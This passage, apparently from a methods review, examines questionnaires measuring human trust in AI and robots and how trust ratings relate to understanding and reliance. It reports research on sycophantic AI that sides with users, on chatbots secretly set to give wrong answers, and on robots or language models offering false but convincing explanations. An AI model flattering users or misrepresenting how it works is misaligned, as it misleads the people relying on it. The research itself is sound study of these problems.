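Sorting words is a different task from judging a machine, a limitation that also applies to the word study behind the Jian scale. When people rate an actual robot or person, the MDMT's subscales often correlate above 0.50, and analyses usually find only two factors. Malle and Ullman reply that ratings on correlated subscales can still change differently in response to new information. They cite an experiment in which learning that an agent was kind changed the benevolence ratings more than the others. This is good evidence because it tests the subscales in use, but they acknowledge that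 the MDMT needs more such tests.

The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) finds that the first version of the MDMT meets 62% of the database's criteria, the same as Körber's TiA, and notes that its developers reported no test of validity. The second version meets only 23%, partly because, according to the database, the paper on it refers readers to a dissertation for much of the information.

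Each MDMT item also has a "Does Not Fit" option. Ullman and Malle (2019) explain in *MDMT* that this option prevents "a forced and possibly meaningless rating", and researchers treat it as a missing value. People choose it more often for simple robots, particularly on the moral subscales, which suggests that they use it as intended.

The "Does Not Fit" option is less suitable when people don't know enough to judge. "Reliable" is a suitable word for a medical AI, so a nurse who has never learned whether the AI was right needs a way to say "I can't tell" instead. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommend adding an option for people who do not have enough information. Researchers who offer both options can distinguish a question that doesn't apply to the system from a respondent who lacks the information to answer it.

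### How missing answers bias the average

Leaving out missing answers skews the average if the people who decline to answer would, on average, have given different ratings from everyone else, as they often would. Suppose 100 nurses rate an AI on the MTQ's performance subscale, to which researchers have added the option "I can't tell". Sixty nurses have used the AI a lot and give it 3.4 on average. The other 40 avoided it because they doubted it from the start, so they have seen too little to judge and choose "I can't tell". If pressed, they would have given it 2.4 on average. The published average is 3.4, but the average for all 100 nurses would have been 3.0.

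The size of the bias is

share who decline × (average of those who answer − average of those who decline).

In this case it is 0.4 × (3.4 − 2.4) = 0.4. In a real study, researchers don't know the second average, but they can calculate how much it could matter. If all 40 nurses had answered 1, the overall average would be 2.44, and if all had answered 4, it would be 3.64. That range is too wide to say whether the nurses as a group think the AI performs well. If only 5% of the answers were missing, the range would be 3.28 to 3.43, and the missing answers would hardly matter.

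This calculation makes sense for people who lack information but could have an opinion. If people decline because the question is absurd, there is no hidden opinion to estimate, and the average describes only those who found the question reasonable. Comparisons between systems can then be badly misleading. Suppose 90% of people rate how ethical a humanoid robot is and give it an average of 4.5 out of 7, while only 30% rate a robot vacuum cleaner and give it 5. The vacuum cleaner scores higher even though most people declined to rate it, and the 30% who did may be those who most readily treat machines as persons. Comparing only the ratings of people who judged both would be fairer, but we would still learn little about everyone else.

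Missing answers also cause problems within one person's score. The MDMT's capacity score is the average of eight items, four on reliability and four on capability. Someone who declines all the reliability items gets a score based on capability alone. This in effect drops a subscale for that person but not for others, so people's ranking can change, as it did for A and B. The MDMT's instructions do not set a minimum number of answers, so researchers have to choose one, for example three of the four items in each subscale.

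Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found that "not applicable" answers had little effect on average trust scores. This is some evidence that the bias is often small, though it comes from only two scenarios with robots. They also warn that researchers can easily misread the scores. If half the participants think "principled" does not apply to a robot, an average of 4 out of 7 does not represent the whole group's view of how principled it is, even if the average would also have been 4 had everyone been required to give a rating.

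People who are tired or in a hurry may also choose "I can't tell" to avoid thinking about a question. Researchers can look for this by checking whether the same people fail attention checks or choose the option more often towards the end of the questionnaire.

### Rewording the items

Researchers can also change an item so that people can answer it. Chen and colleagues took their items from the Jian scale and from Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, and they list each original next to the new version with a reason for the change. They changed an item about believing a system's advice without knowing for certain that it is correct, because there is no clear standard for when an earnings estimate is correct. If the tool predicts $20 an hour and two drivers each earn $18, one may call the estimate right and the other may call it wrong.

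| Original | Version for gig drivers | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Believing advice without knowing that it is correct | Finding the suggested times good without knowing that they will maximise earnings or minimise hours | From correctness to the driver's own goal |
| "The system is deceptive" | "I felt that the recommended schedule was misleading" | The suggestion of bad intent is gone |
| "I like using the system for decision making" | Wanting to use the tool to choose driving hours in future | From liking to intention |
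| Believing the system over oneself when uncertain | Following the schedule that day when unsure when to drive | From belief to behaviour |

All the new versions are easier for a driver to answer, but several no longer measure the same thing as the originals. A schedule can mislead by accident, so the second item is now less about the system's intentions and more about its performance. The third is now about intending to rely on the tool, and the last is about actually relying on it. This matters because Chen and colleagues also studied whether trust goes with willingness to rely on the tool. If the trust score includes a statement about having followed the schedule, the two are almost certain to be related to some degree.

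The drivers were able to judge accuracy roughly. Every day they reported whether they had earned less than the tool's estimate, about the same or more, with "not sure" as a separate answer. They reported about the same in 49% of cases, more in 23% and less in 28%. When a tool's output is not simply right or wrong, a question about the size or direction of the error may therefore work better than one about correctness. The analysis lost some of this detail by treating the estimate as accurate whenever drivers felt they had earned at least as much as it predicted, so a tool that always predicted far too little would have been counted as accurate.

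Merwin and colleagues replaced the word "system" with "arm" in statements from the Jian scale, despite published advice against changing the items. Their participants saw a hand and arm reach out from behind a curtain and then rated their trust in it. In a pilot test, some people who saw the human hand thought that "the system" meant the stage. The change was probably necessary, since ratings of the stage provide no information about trust in the hand. But "The system has integrity" is already a strange statement about a machine, and "The arm has integrity" is stranger. People who saw the human hand may also have rated the person it belonged to.

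The reworded scale had an alpha of 0.83, but that does not show what people had in mind when they rated "the arm".

### Why the original evidence no longer applies

Roesler and colleagues tested the MTQ with all four subscales and its original wording. How much of their evidence applies to an adapted version depends on what was changed.

Dropping a complete subscale does the least damage to the others. If each item reflects only its own dimension, the loadings of the transparency items do not depend on whether the questionnaire also has performance items. But people may interpret the remaining items differently when the others are removed. For example, people may be more likely to let their view of a system's reliability affect their utility ratings if they have not just rated reliability separately. The evidence that the full MTQ measures trust as a whole also no longer applies, because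 the shortened version has different content.

Cutting items within a subscale also makes its score less reliable. Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire has five items for each of five aspects of trust, and Chen and colleagues used one item per aspect before the drivers had tried the tool. If the items correlate at 0.5, five together have a reliability of 0.83 and one alone has 0.50. Using fewer items made sense because drivers had to answer questions every day. But the daily survey had no item on technical competence, so the drivers rated the tool's competence only before they had worked with it.

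Chen and colleagues also used different items before, during and after the week with the tool. They were right to analyse the three trust scores separately, because a rise from one survey to another could have come from easier items.

Rewording can change an item's loading and intercept, so the new version may fail tests of measurement invariance even if it looks almost identical to the original. To check, researchers could choose a system for which both versions make sense and randomly assign half the participants to each version. If the loadings and intercepts match, they can apply earlier evidence about the original to the new version with more confidence. This usually takes hundreds of people, so it is worth doing for a version that many studies will use, but rarely for a single experiment with 12 participants.

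### What ordinary users can judge about a language model

The choice of dimensions matters even more for a new questionnaire, because its developers can leave out what people cannot judge. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models* (Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the PT-LLM-8, in which people rate the language model they use most. Its eight items all begin with "I trust my primary LLM will", and people answer on a scale from 0 to 10, with no option for those who can't tell.

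The dimensions come from TrustLLM, a framework that researchers had used to test 16 language models on more than 30 datasets. Such tests can reveal things that no single user would notice. Because of this, Yankouskaya and colleagues worded the items around what users get from the model rather than how it works internally, and they included only people who used their model almost daily or relied on it heavily. They also replaced the machine ethics dimension with an item about compliance with laws and regulations, because they saw no way to word machine ethics so that people could judge it reliably.

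The table below shows the averages and standard deviations of answers from 752 users in the United Kingdom. The last column gives the evidence an ordinary user is likely to have.

| The model will... | Mean | SD | What a user can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| perform well across topics | 7.95 | 1.72 | Their own use, on the topics they know |
| comply with laws and regulations | 7.65 | 2.02 | Very little without legal knowledge |
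| avoid harmful content | 7.50 | 2.16 | Their own conversations, where it may be rare |
| explain how it produces its answers | 7.30 | 2.10 | Whether the explanations seem clear |
| use feedback to correct errors | 7.22 | 2.20 | Corrections within a conversation, but not later changes to the model |
| be factually accurate | 7.07 | 1.84 | Any answers they have checked |
| be unbiased and fair | 6.78 | 2.35 | Their own answers, but not how the model treats others |
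| keep personal data secure | 5.93 | 2.68 | The company's promises, reputation and news reports |

Users can judge robustness, the first item in the table, better than most of the others, though they may overlook errors on topics they know little about. Privacy is much harder to judge because a company can misuse people's data without their noticing. Legal compliance is hard to judge too. "Complies with relevant laws" is a clearer statement than one about machine ethics, but people can understand it without knowing whether it is true.

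The ratings do not show that people recognised these limits. People were more confident that their model obeys the law than that it gets facts right, although facts are much easier to check. Perhaps they assumed that a large company would not sell an illegal product. Privacy had the lowest average and the largest spread, which could reflect guessing, but people may also really disagree about how far to trust technology companies with their data. The item on the law had a smaller spread than the one on fairness, so the spread is a poor guide to what people know.

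Ratings of data security correlated at 0.66 with ratings of accuracy, slightly more than ratings of performance across topics did (0.61). A model that gives accurate answers need not protect people's data, so many users probably relied partly on a general impression. A single factor also accounted for about 64% of the variation in the answers. But ratings of data security correlated at only 0.48 with performance across topics, so people did not give the same answer to everything. The shared opening, "I trust my primary LLM will", may also have made the answers more alike.

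Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend using the overall score, and looking at single items when researchers need insight into a particular dimension. The overall score, with an alpha of 0.90, is a reasonable measure of how favourably people regard their model. The items on accuracy and robustness can reflect people's experience, while those on privacy and the law mainly reflect reputation and assumptions. The privacy and law items can still help explain why people do or do not type medical details into a chatbot, since people act on what they believe. Adding a "not enough information" option would show how many frequent users think they can judge these matters.

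### What to report about an adapted questionnaire

A study that uses an adapted questionnaire should give readers enough detail to work out what its scores mean:

- **The items.** Print every item as participants saw it, next to the original and with the reason for any change, as Chen and colleagues did. If researchers shortened a subscale, they should say which items they removed.
- **The omitted subscales.** Explain why participants could not judge the dimension and when the researchers decided to leave it out. Someone who drops a subscale after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, drop the one that contradicts their hypothesis.
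- **What participants knew.** Describe how long they used the system, whether they learned when it was right, and whether the task had a right answer.
- **Missing answers.** Give the number of "does not fit" and "can't tell" answers for each item and each system. State how many items a person had to answer to get a subscale score, and how far the averages could move if the missing answers were all very low or all very high.
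- **The scores.** Report each subscale separately, with its reliability in the new sample. A composite without performance needs a name of its own, such as "average of utility, purpose and transparency", so that nobody mistakes it for an MTQ total.

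## Ratings of transparency and purpose compared with the facts

Someone who agrees with "The way the system works is clear to me" is reporting a feeling of understanding, which can be wrong. People often think they understand how a zip or a flush toilet works until they have to explain it, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a paper on how people misread explanations of AI decisions, cites an argument that simplified explanations of single decisions encourage the same illusion about AI. It also cites evidence that people can misinterpret an explanation they find very easy to follow.

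A purpose rating records a belief about intentions, which users can rarely check. Ratings of transparency and purpose can therefore change while the system stays the same. A friendlier name may make a robot seem easier to understand, and a newspaper report about its maker may make people question whose interests the robot serves.

### One robot with two descriptions

In 2023, Roesler tested how a robot's errors and the way it is described affect trust. The 51 participants worked with an industrial robot on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The robot moved towards a peg to indicate which disk to pick up, then towards the peg where it should go. Participants followed these directions, checked them against a printed solution, and had to press a mock emergency button if the two differed.

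Beforehand, some participants read that the robot was a colleague named Paul with humanlike characteristics, while others read that it was a tool, model PR-5, with technical specifications. The robot directed three puzzles correctly and made an error in the next three. For some participants, it indicated a wrong peg without breaking the rules, which Roesler called a comprehensible failure because a person might do the same. For the rest, it directed them to put a larger disk on a smaller one, which Roesler called incomprehensible. Everyone filled in the MTQ after the error.

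People who had read about Paul rated the robot's transparency 3.02 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.59 among those who had read about PR-5. The robot used the same preprogrammed movements under both names, so its real transparency did not differ. If anything, the PR-5 group had more information about the machine, because their description included technical specifications. Roesler suggests that a humanlike description leads people to apply what they know about other people, which makes an unfamiliar machine seem less mysterious. Roesler also warns that people may end up with a wrong idea of how the robot works.

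Every group got a description, though, so the name Paul may not have raised the ratings. The technical specifications may instead have lowered them by reminding people how little they knew about robots.

Purpose ratings instead differed with the kind of error, averaging 3.38 after the comprehensible failure and 3.05 after the incomprehensible one, although the intentions behind the robot were the same. The robot's behaviour did differ here, but that gave participants new evidence about its competence, not its purpose. Oddly, breaking the basic rule of the puzzle lowered ratings of purpose but had no significant effect on ratings of performance.

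General trust fell from about 85 out of 100 before the error to 64 after it. It did not differ significantly between Paul and PR-5 at any point.

These results are tentative because Roesler ran out of time to recruit the planned number of participants. With about 25 people on each side of a comparison, a difference has to reach roughly 0.56 standard deviations to be significant. The differences in transparency and purpose were both slightly above 0.7, but significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect.

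Roesler also checked whether participants had noticed the intended differences, and found no sign that they had. They did not rate Paul as significantly more humanlike than PR-5, and they were not significantly more likely to say they could have made the comprehensible error themselves. Participants were randomly assigned to the texts and errors, so any real effect must still come from something in those texts or errors, but it may have little to do with humanlikeness or comprehensibility.

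The number of tests is another weakness. Roesler tested each of the four subscales for an effect of the description, the error, and the combination of the two, which makes 12 tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, and of at least two, about 12%. A strict correction for 12 tests requires a p-value below about 0.004, but the p-values for transparency and purpose were 0.011 and 0.016. The experiment illustrates well how ratings can differ from the facts, but someone should repeat it with more people before designers conclude that a human name makes a robot seem clearer.

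### How people infer a system's properties from cues

The trustworthiness assessment model of Schlicker and colleagues offers a general account of such errors. It adapts psychological models of how people judge each other's personalities. People cannot directly observe how trustworthy a system is, so they infer it from cues, such as its outputs, its manual, the look of its interface or the maker's logo. According to the model, the accuracy of their judgement depends on four things:

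- **relevance**, or how closely the cue is related to the system's real properties;
- **availability**, or whether the user has access to the cue;
- **detection**, or whether the user notices it;
- **utilization**, or whether the user interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight.

A simple case shows how these combine. Suppose a rating depends on the system only through one cue, and all the relationships are linear. Then

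accuracy = (correlation between property and cue) × (correlation between cue and rating),

where accuracy is the correlation between the property and the rating. A cue that correlates at 0.8 with the property and at 0.5 with people's ratings gives an accuracy of 0.4. If the cue has nothing to do with the property, accuracy is zero however strongly people rely on it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that humanlike design may be such a cue, because a designer can give it to any system, whatever that system can do.

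The model is about trustworthiness in general, but it can be applied to each MTQ subscale.

| MTQ subscale | A relevant cue | Why it may not help | A weak cue that may raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results of large tests on similar cases | Users may give more weight to a few experiences of their own | A polished interface |
| Utility | Time and errors with and without the system | Few people do the same work both ways | Praise from a colleague with a different job |
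| Purpose | How the maker earns money from the system | The maker may not publish it | A friendly tone or a familiar logo |
| Transparency | Whether the user's predictions of the output come true | Few people test their predictions | A human name or a fluent explanation |

Many of the cues people use to judge a system, especially its purpose, come from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call information from someone else's assessment a "secondary cue". Examples are a certification label or a chief executive's speech recommending the system. These cues save time, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them. A hospital manager may praise an AI system because it cuts costs, and a radiologist may take the praise as a sign that the system is good for patients.

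The model also distinguishes an accurate judgement from a justified one. A judgement is justified if the person made sensible use of the cues they had, even if those cues were misleading. If a company hides the commissions that its chatbot earns, customers who rate the chatbot's purpose highly are wrong, but their judgement may be justified. Training them to think harder would not help much, because they would still lack the hidden information.

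### An AI that takes the user's side

People may also treat agreement as a cue. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The experiments included a total of 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts posted to an online forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the language model GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

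Participants rated their trust from 0 to 7 on the MDMT. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report using four MDMT items to measure performance trust and six to measure moral trust. The table shows how much higher trust was when the reply took the participant's side, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|---|
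| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral style | 804 | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict is a reasonable but imperfect standard. By that standard, the sycophantic replies contained worse advice, yet participants considered the source of those replies more capable and more moral.

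The live chat results are harder to interpret because nobody had judged who was right in these conflicts. The comparison model also treated people's actions as unjustified whatever they had done, so distrusting it may have been reasonable. None of the experiments had a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The differences could therefore come from more trust in an AI that agrees, less trust in one that criticises, or both.

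Participants' comments suggest that many did not notice the bias. They called the AI "objective" or "fair" about as often when it had taken their side as when it had criticised them, according to the preprint.

The label on a reply also affected trust. Participants rated identical replies 1.09 points higher on moral trust and 0.56 points higher on performance trust if they believed that a person had written them. In the 2022 MTQ experiment, by contrast, human support mainly affected performance scores. Advice on a personal conflict probably gives people more reason to think about the adviser's morals.

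A moral trust score may therefore be high partly because the system agreed with the person. The same could be true of the MTQ's purpose subscale, which also concerns good intentions, although Cheng and colleagues did not use it. The effect is too small to explain every high score, but it could reverse the ranking of two chatbots whose scores differ by less than half a point. Researchers who compare chatbots should record how often each one agreed with its users and check whether the difference in trust remains among people whom the chatbots contradicted. Without that check, a company that releases the version with the highest trust score may be choosing the one that flatters users most.

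A chatbot's developers may sincerely want to help people, but training it to please users in the moment can still teach it to flatter them. A user who rates its purpose highly may be right about the developers' intentions but wrong about whether the chatbot serves the user's interests.

### Testing what people understand

Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, explicitly distinguish perceived from actual transparency. They developed two ten-item questionnaires, which people answer on a scale from 1 to 7. TechTra-P measures perceived transparency with items such as "It seems transparent to me how the technological product works". TechTra-N uses the same items with "should be" instead of "seems", to measure how much transparency people want. The items also cover topics such as accuracy, personal data and what the product will do next. Hein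 and colleagues suspect that transparency subscales in trust questionnaires, including the MTQ's, omit some of these topics.

They write that the scales are not meant to determine whether a technology is actually transparent. Their working definition of actual transparency is that the user has an adequate mental model of the technology, meaning a roughly correct idea of what it is doing and how. Finding out whether users have such a model requires questions that test what they know about the technology.

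In one of their own experiments, a humanoid robot called Pepper, secretly controlled by a person, appeared to guess the ages of 73 participants and identify a flower that each of them held up. The age "estimate" was the age that the participant had entered on a form plus one year, and the hidden person identified the flower over a video link. For 34 participants, the robot also explained how it had supposedly done this. The explanations were false, so the people who heard them had, if anything, a worse idea of how the robot worked. Yet they gave it an average of 4.69 for perceived transparency, compared with 3.96 in the group without explanations. One wrote that "he precisely explained how he managed to do so". Their average ratings were higher on all ten items, even the one on what the robot would do next, which an explanation of its age estimates hardly covers.

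Hein and colleagues tested whether TechTra-P would detect a change in design. It did, but its ratings could not have shown that the explanation was untrue.

This is a particular problem with language models, which can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people a model's answers to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and asked those who also saw an explanation whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the explanations that a different model had written afterwards to defend the answer, but for only 57% of the reasoning texts that the original model had produced before answering. The second model had played no part in reaching the answer, though the original model's reasoning texts may not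 faithfully reflect its computations either. Participants may have been judging how well each text read.

A knowledge question, in contrast, has an answer that researchers can check. For Roesler's robot, it could be:

*Suppose you put a disk on the wrong peg by mistake. What will the robot do next?*

- *Point out the mistake*
- *Change its next instruction to fit the new position*
- *Continue with its planned movements*
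- *I don't know*

The right answer is that the robot will continue, because Roesler had programmed its movements in advance. Someone who sees the robot as an attentive colleague might expect it to notice the mistake. If the people who read about Paul gave higher transparency ratings but did worse on such questions, that would be good evidence that the description had created an illusion. Without answers to such questions, we know that the robot behaved the same way for both groups, but not how well either group understood it.

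Questions about purpose can cover incentives, which are easier to verify than intentions. For example, researchers could ask, "Does the maker of this assistant earn a commission if you choose the plan it recommends?"

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding in two other ways in a study of 200 people. Participants saw curves with a highlighted region that supposedly showed what an AI had used to sort each curve into class A or class B. After 20 practice trials with feedback, they predicted the class of 20 new curves and then described the AI's rule in their own words. The real rule was that a peak in the relevant region meant class A and a valley meant class B.

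Among people who saw accurate highlighting, 69% of predictions were right, compared with 50% for guessing. If everyone either knew the rule perfectly or guessed, the share who knew it would be

(0.69 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.38.

Only 14 of the 51 people in this group (27%) described the right pattern. Some participants in the study predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so it is better to use more than one kind of question.

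Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations, including how well they felt they understood. These ratings correlated with correct predictions only in the group with fully accurate highlighting. Users of real AI systems seldom know how accurate an explanation is, so they cannot tell whether their ratings are a good guide to what they have learned.

### Why perceptions matter in their own right

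Hein and colleagues argue that perceived transparency is worth studying even where it differs from the facts, because it affects people's satisfaction, trust and whether they use a technology. A patient who finds a medical AI opaque may refuse it even if its documentation is good. A knowledge test might not explain the refusal, because it could show that the patient understands the AI quite well.

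There is some evidence that making a system seem clearer increases trust in it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of 128 people, adding AI-written explanations to charts about AI decisions raised ratings of both understanding and trust. Neither rating measures whether people read the charts correctly, but both are needed to learn how people will receive such charts.

Designers can also use perceptions to learn what people feel they are missing. In the experiment with Pepper, participants most wanted to know how far they could trust the robot (6.45 out of 7) and what personal data it used (6.22). They cared least about how it worked (5.26), the subject of the MTQ item "The way the system works is clear to me". What people want also varies by product. In a survey of 191 people by Hein and colleagues, a washing machine seemed the most transparent of three technologies and an AI chatbot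 the least, and respondents most wanted transparency from the chatbot.

This is a good argument for measuring perceptions, but not for using them as evidence about the system. People do not always benefit from the systems they adopt. In the study of sycophancy, participants were about 13% more willing to return to the AI that took their side, even though it made them less willing to apologise or make amends.

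Researchers can tell which problem they need to solve if they collect answers to knowledge questions along with the ratings, because ratings alone do not distinguish between the two columns of this table.

| | Mostly right answers | Mostly wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **High transparency rating** | The person understands the system and knows it | The person has a false sense of understanding, and more reassuring explanations could make it worse |
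| **Low transparency rating** | The person understands more than they think, and practice with feedback may give them confidence | The person knows that they do not understand, and needs better information |

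## How well trust scores predict reliance

Even when people misjudge a system, their trust ratings can predict their behavior well, because people act on what they believe. A hospital might hope to use a questionnaire to predict which of its radiologists will follow an AI and which will ignore it.

Many researchers treat trust and reliance as the same thing. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise work on AI coding assistants for equating trust with the likelihood that people accept generated content. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, finds the same practice in research on automation. If a study defines trust as accepting the output, trust predicts reliance perfectly, but only because the two are the same measure.

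### Why people act against their trust

An operator may trust a system and still do the job by hand because they trust themselves more. In one of Patton's experiments, participants ran a simulated warehouse alongside a second task and could choose whether to use automation. Those whose trust was high relative to their self-confidence used it more. Suppose people rate both from 0 to 100 and use a system whenever their trust is higher than their self-confidence. Someone who rates trust at 75 and self-confidence at 85 would work by hand, while someone who rates them at 50 and 35 would use the system despite trusting it much less.

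This limits what a trust score can predict. If trust and self-confidence vary equally across people and correlate at ρ, trust correlates with the gap between them at

√((1 − ρ) / 2).

If reliance rose in exact proportion to the gap between trust and self-confidence, trust alone would correlate with reliance at 0.71 if trust and self-confidence were uncorrelated, and at 0.50 if they correlated at 0.5.

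According to Patton, people usually depend more on automation as their tasks get harder, though a few studies found the opposite. Someone at the limit of their capacity may have to give the system part of the work, whatever they think of it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often rely on automation they know is flawed so that they can save mental effort for other tasks.

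The effect of time pressure is harder to predict, because a deadline leaves less time to think but also less time to type a question to a chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people consult a chatbot while they solved short reasoning problems. People with 30 seconds per problem opened it on 50% of problems, and people with unlimited time opened it on 54%.

Whether people check a system's output also depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a check takes a nurse 2 minutes and an undetected error causes 40 minutes of extra work. Checking saves time only if more than 2/40, or 5%, of outputs are wrong. A nurse who thinks the system errs in 1% of cases and one who thinks it errs in 4% will both skip the check, although their trust differs. If new software cuts the check to 30 seconds, the threshold falls to 1.25%, and the second nurse will start checking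 without trusting the system any less.

Some people have to use a system whether or not they trust it. A clerk whose employer has replaced paper forms with a program must use the program, so a low trust score won't predict how often they use it. Patton cites a theory by Hoff and Bashir that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide, or cannot judge how much the automation is helping them. If the theory is right, trust scores would be least useful for predicting reliance in the same tasks where people cannot answer the performance items.

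People may also follow a system they distrust because nothing bad will happen if it is wrong. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) propose that trust affects reliance only when people face a clear choice and some risk. They told one group of participants that poor performance would mean staying longer without extra pay. Trust helped explain how that group responded to an alarm system, but not how the group without this penalty responded. Many laboratory experiments involve no real risk, so they may underestimate how much trust matters at work.

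### What the behavioural measures leave out

Low correlations between trust and reliance can also come from the way researchers measure reliance. The table lists the main options.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Whether the person turns the system on or consults it | What the person does with the output |
| Agreement | How often the person's answer matches the system's | Whether the person would have given that answer anyway |
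| Switching | How often the person changes a first answer to match the advice | All cases in which the first answer already matched |
| Weight of advice | How far a person moves a numerical estimate towards the advice | Whether people compromise or adopt some advice completely |
| Checking | How often the person looks at the raw data behind the output | Why they looked, and whether it changed their decision |

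Agreement is the easiest to record and the easiest to misread. Suppose a radiologist ignores an AI completely and sorts nodules into benign and malignant with 80% accuracy, while the AI has 90% accuracy. If their errors are independent, they agree in

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of cases. A colleague who also ignores the AI but is right only 60% of the time agrees with it in 58%. The more skilled radiologist seems to rely on the AI more, although neither relies on it at all.

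Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for an answer before they show the advice. They can then count switches or, with numerical answers, calculate the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If an investor plans to put $40 into a fund, hears a recommendation of $80 and settles on $60, the weight of advice is 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it scores 1. An average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it. The measure can also produce extreme scores when the first answer is close to the advice. With the same $80 recommendation, an investor who planned to invest $78 and then chose $74 would score −2, and a few such scores can distort an average.

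However, asking people for a first answer changes the task. Those who have committed to an answer may be less willing to take the advice than people who see it straight away, as many users do at work.

How often people check a system should reflect their trust fairly directly, since a person who trusts a system should feel less need to watch it. Patton describes an experiment in which an alarm system often missed problems, and operators responded by checking the task more often while the alarm was silent. But checking can also vary for reasons other than trust, since a new user may look at the raw data out of curiosity and an experienced one may not look because they are busy.

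Researchers who study alarm systems often distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance in a narrow sense, which is taking silence as a sign that all is well. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, while missed problems mainly weaken reliance. One overall trust score cannot predict both, because an operator may respond to every alarm and still keep checking when there is none.

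### A failure can lower trust and reliance together

In some experiments, trust and behaviour rise and fall together. In an online experiment reported in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023), participants did a simulated medical X-ray task with support from an adviser described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. Trust ratings, estimates of the adviser's reliability and trusting behaviour all grew at first, declined after the failures and then recovered. The recovery takes time. *Imperfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Manzey and colleagues) describes trust as building up slowly over a number of correct recommendations.

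Participants trusted the expert more than the AI, and the AI more than the novice. The type of adviser did not affect how much they forgave a failure.

The parallel rise and fall shows that one experience can change both attitude and behaviour, but not that we can use trust scores to identify the people who rely most on a system. These invented figures for three people illustrate the difference.

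| | Trust before a failure | Trust after it | Advice followed before | Advice followed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90 | 70 | 70% | 60% |
| Person B | 70 | 50 | 90% | 80% |
| Person C | 50 | 30 | 70% | 60% |

After the failure, each person's trust score falls by 20 points and they follow the system's advice 10 percentage points less often, so trust and reliance are perfectly correlated within each person. Across the three people, the correlation is zero both before and after the failure. Person A trusts the system most but follows it no more often than Person C, perhaps because A is also more self-confident.

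Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the published evidence in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was "quite low" on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made automation more reliable, both trust and dependence increased, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. An improvement that raises trust by ten points out of 100 might raise use by about five percentage points.

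Such averages rest on little evidence because few studies measure both trust and behaviour and report how they correlate. In a dissertation reviewing the same question, Patton found 14 articles on trust and dependence in general, four that varied workload and six that varied reliability. The studies also used different questionnaires at different points, which probably explains some of the variation in their results.

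### People who trust AI more adopt more of its wrong answers

Shaw and Nave's experiments seem to contradict the review, because trust was one of their strongest predictors. They used seven problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

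In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. After the problems, they filled in a three-item trust scale based on the Jian scale. The odds of following a wrong answer were 3.47 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 6.73). This estimate implies that if someone with average trust follows 80% of wrong answers (odds of 4 to 1), a similar person one standard deviation higher in trust would follow about 93%, and one a standard deviation lower would follow about 54%.

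The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, a problem that makes agreement hard to interpret in general. Another 121 people worked without the chatbot and got only 45.8% of the problems right. Among people with access, accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower, at 31.5%, on problems for which the chatbot had the wrong answer, although they consulted it on only 53% of these. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, its wrong answers led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.53). In many of the other cases, people would have been wrong anyway.

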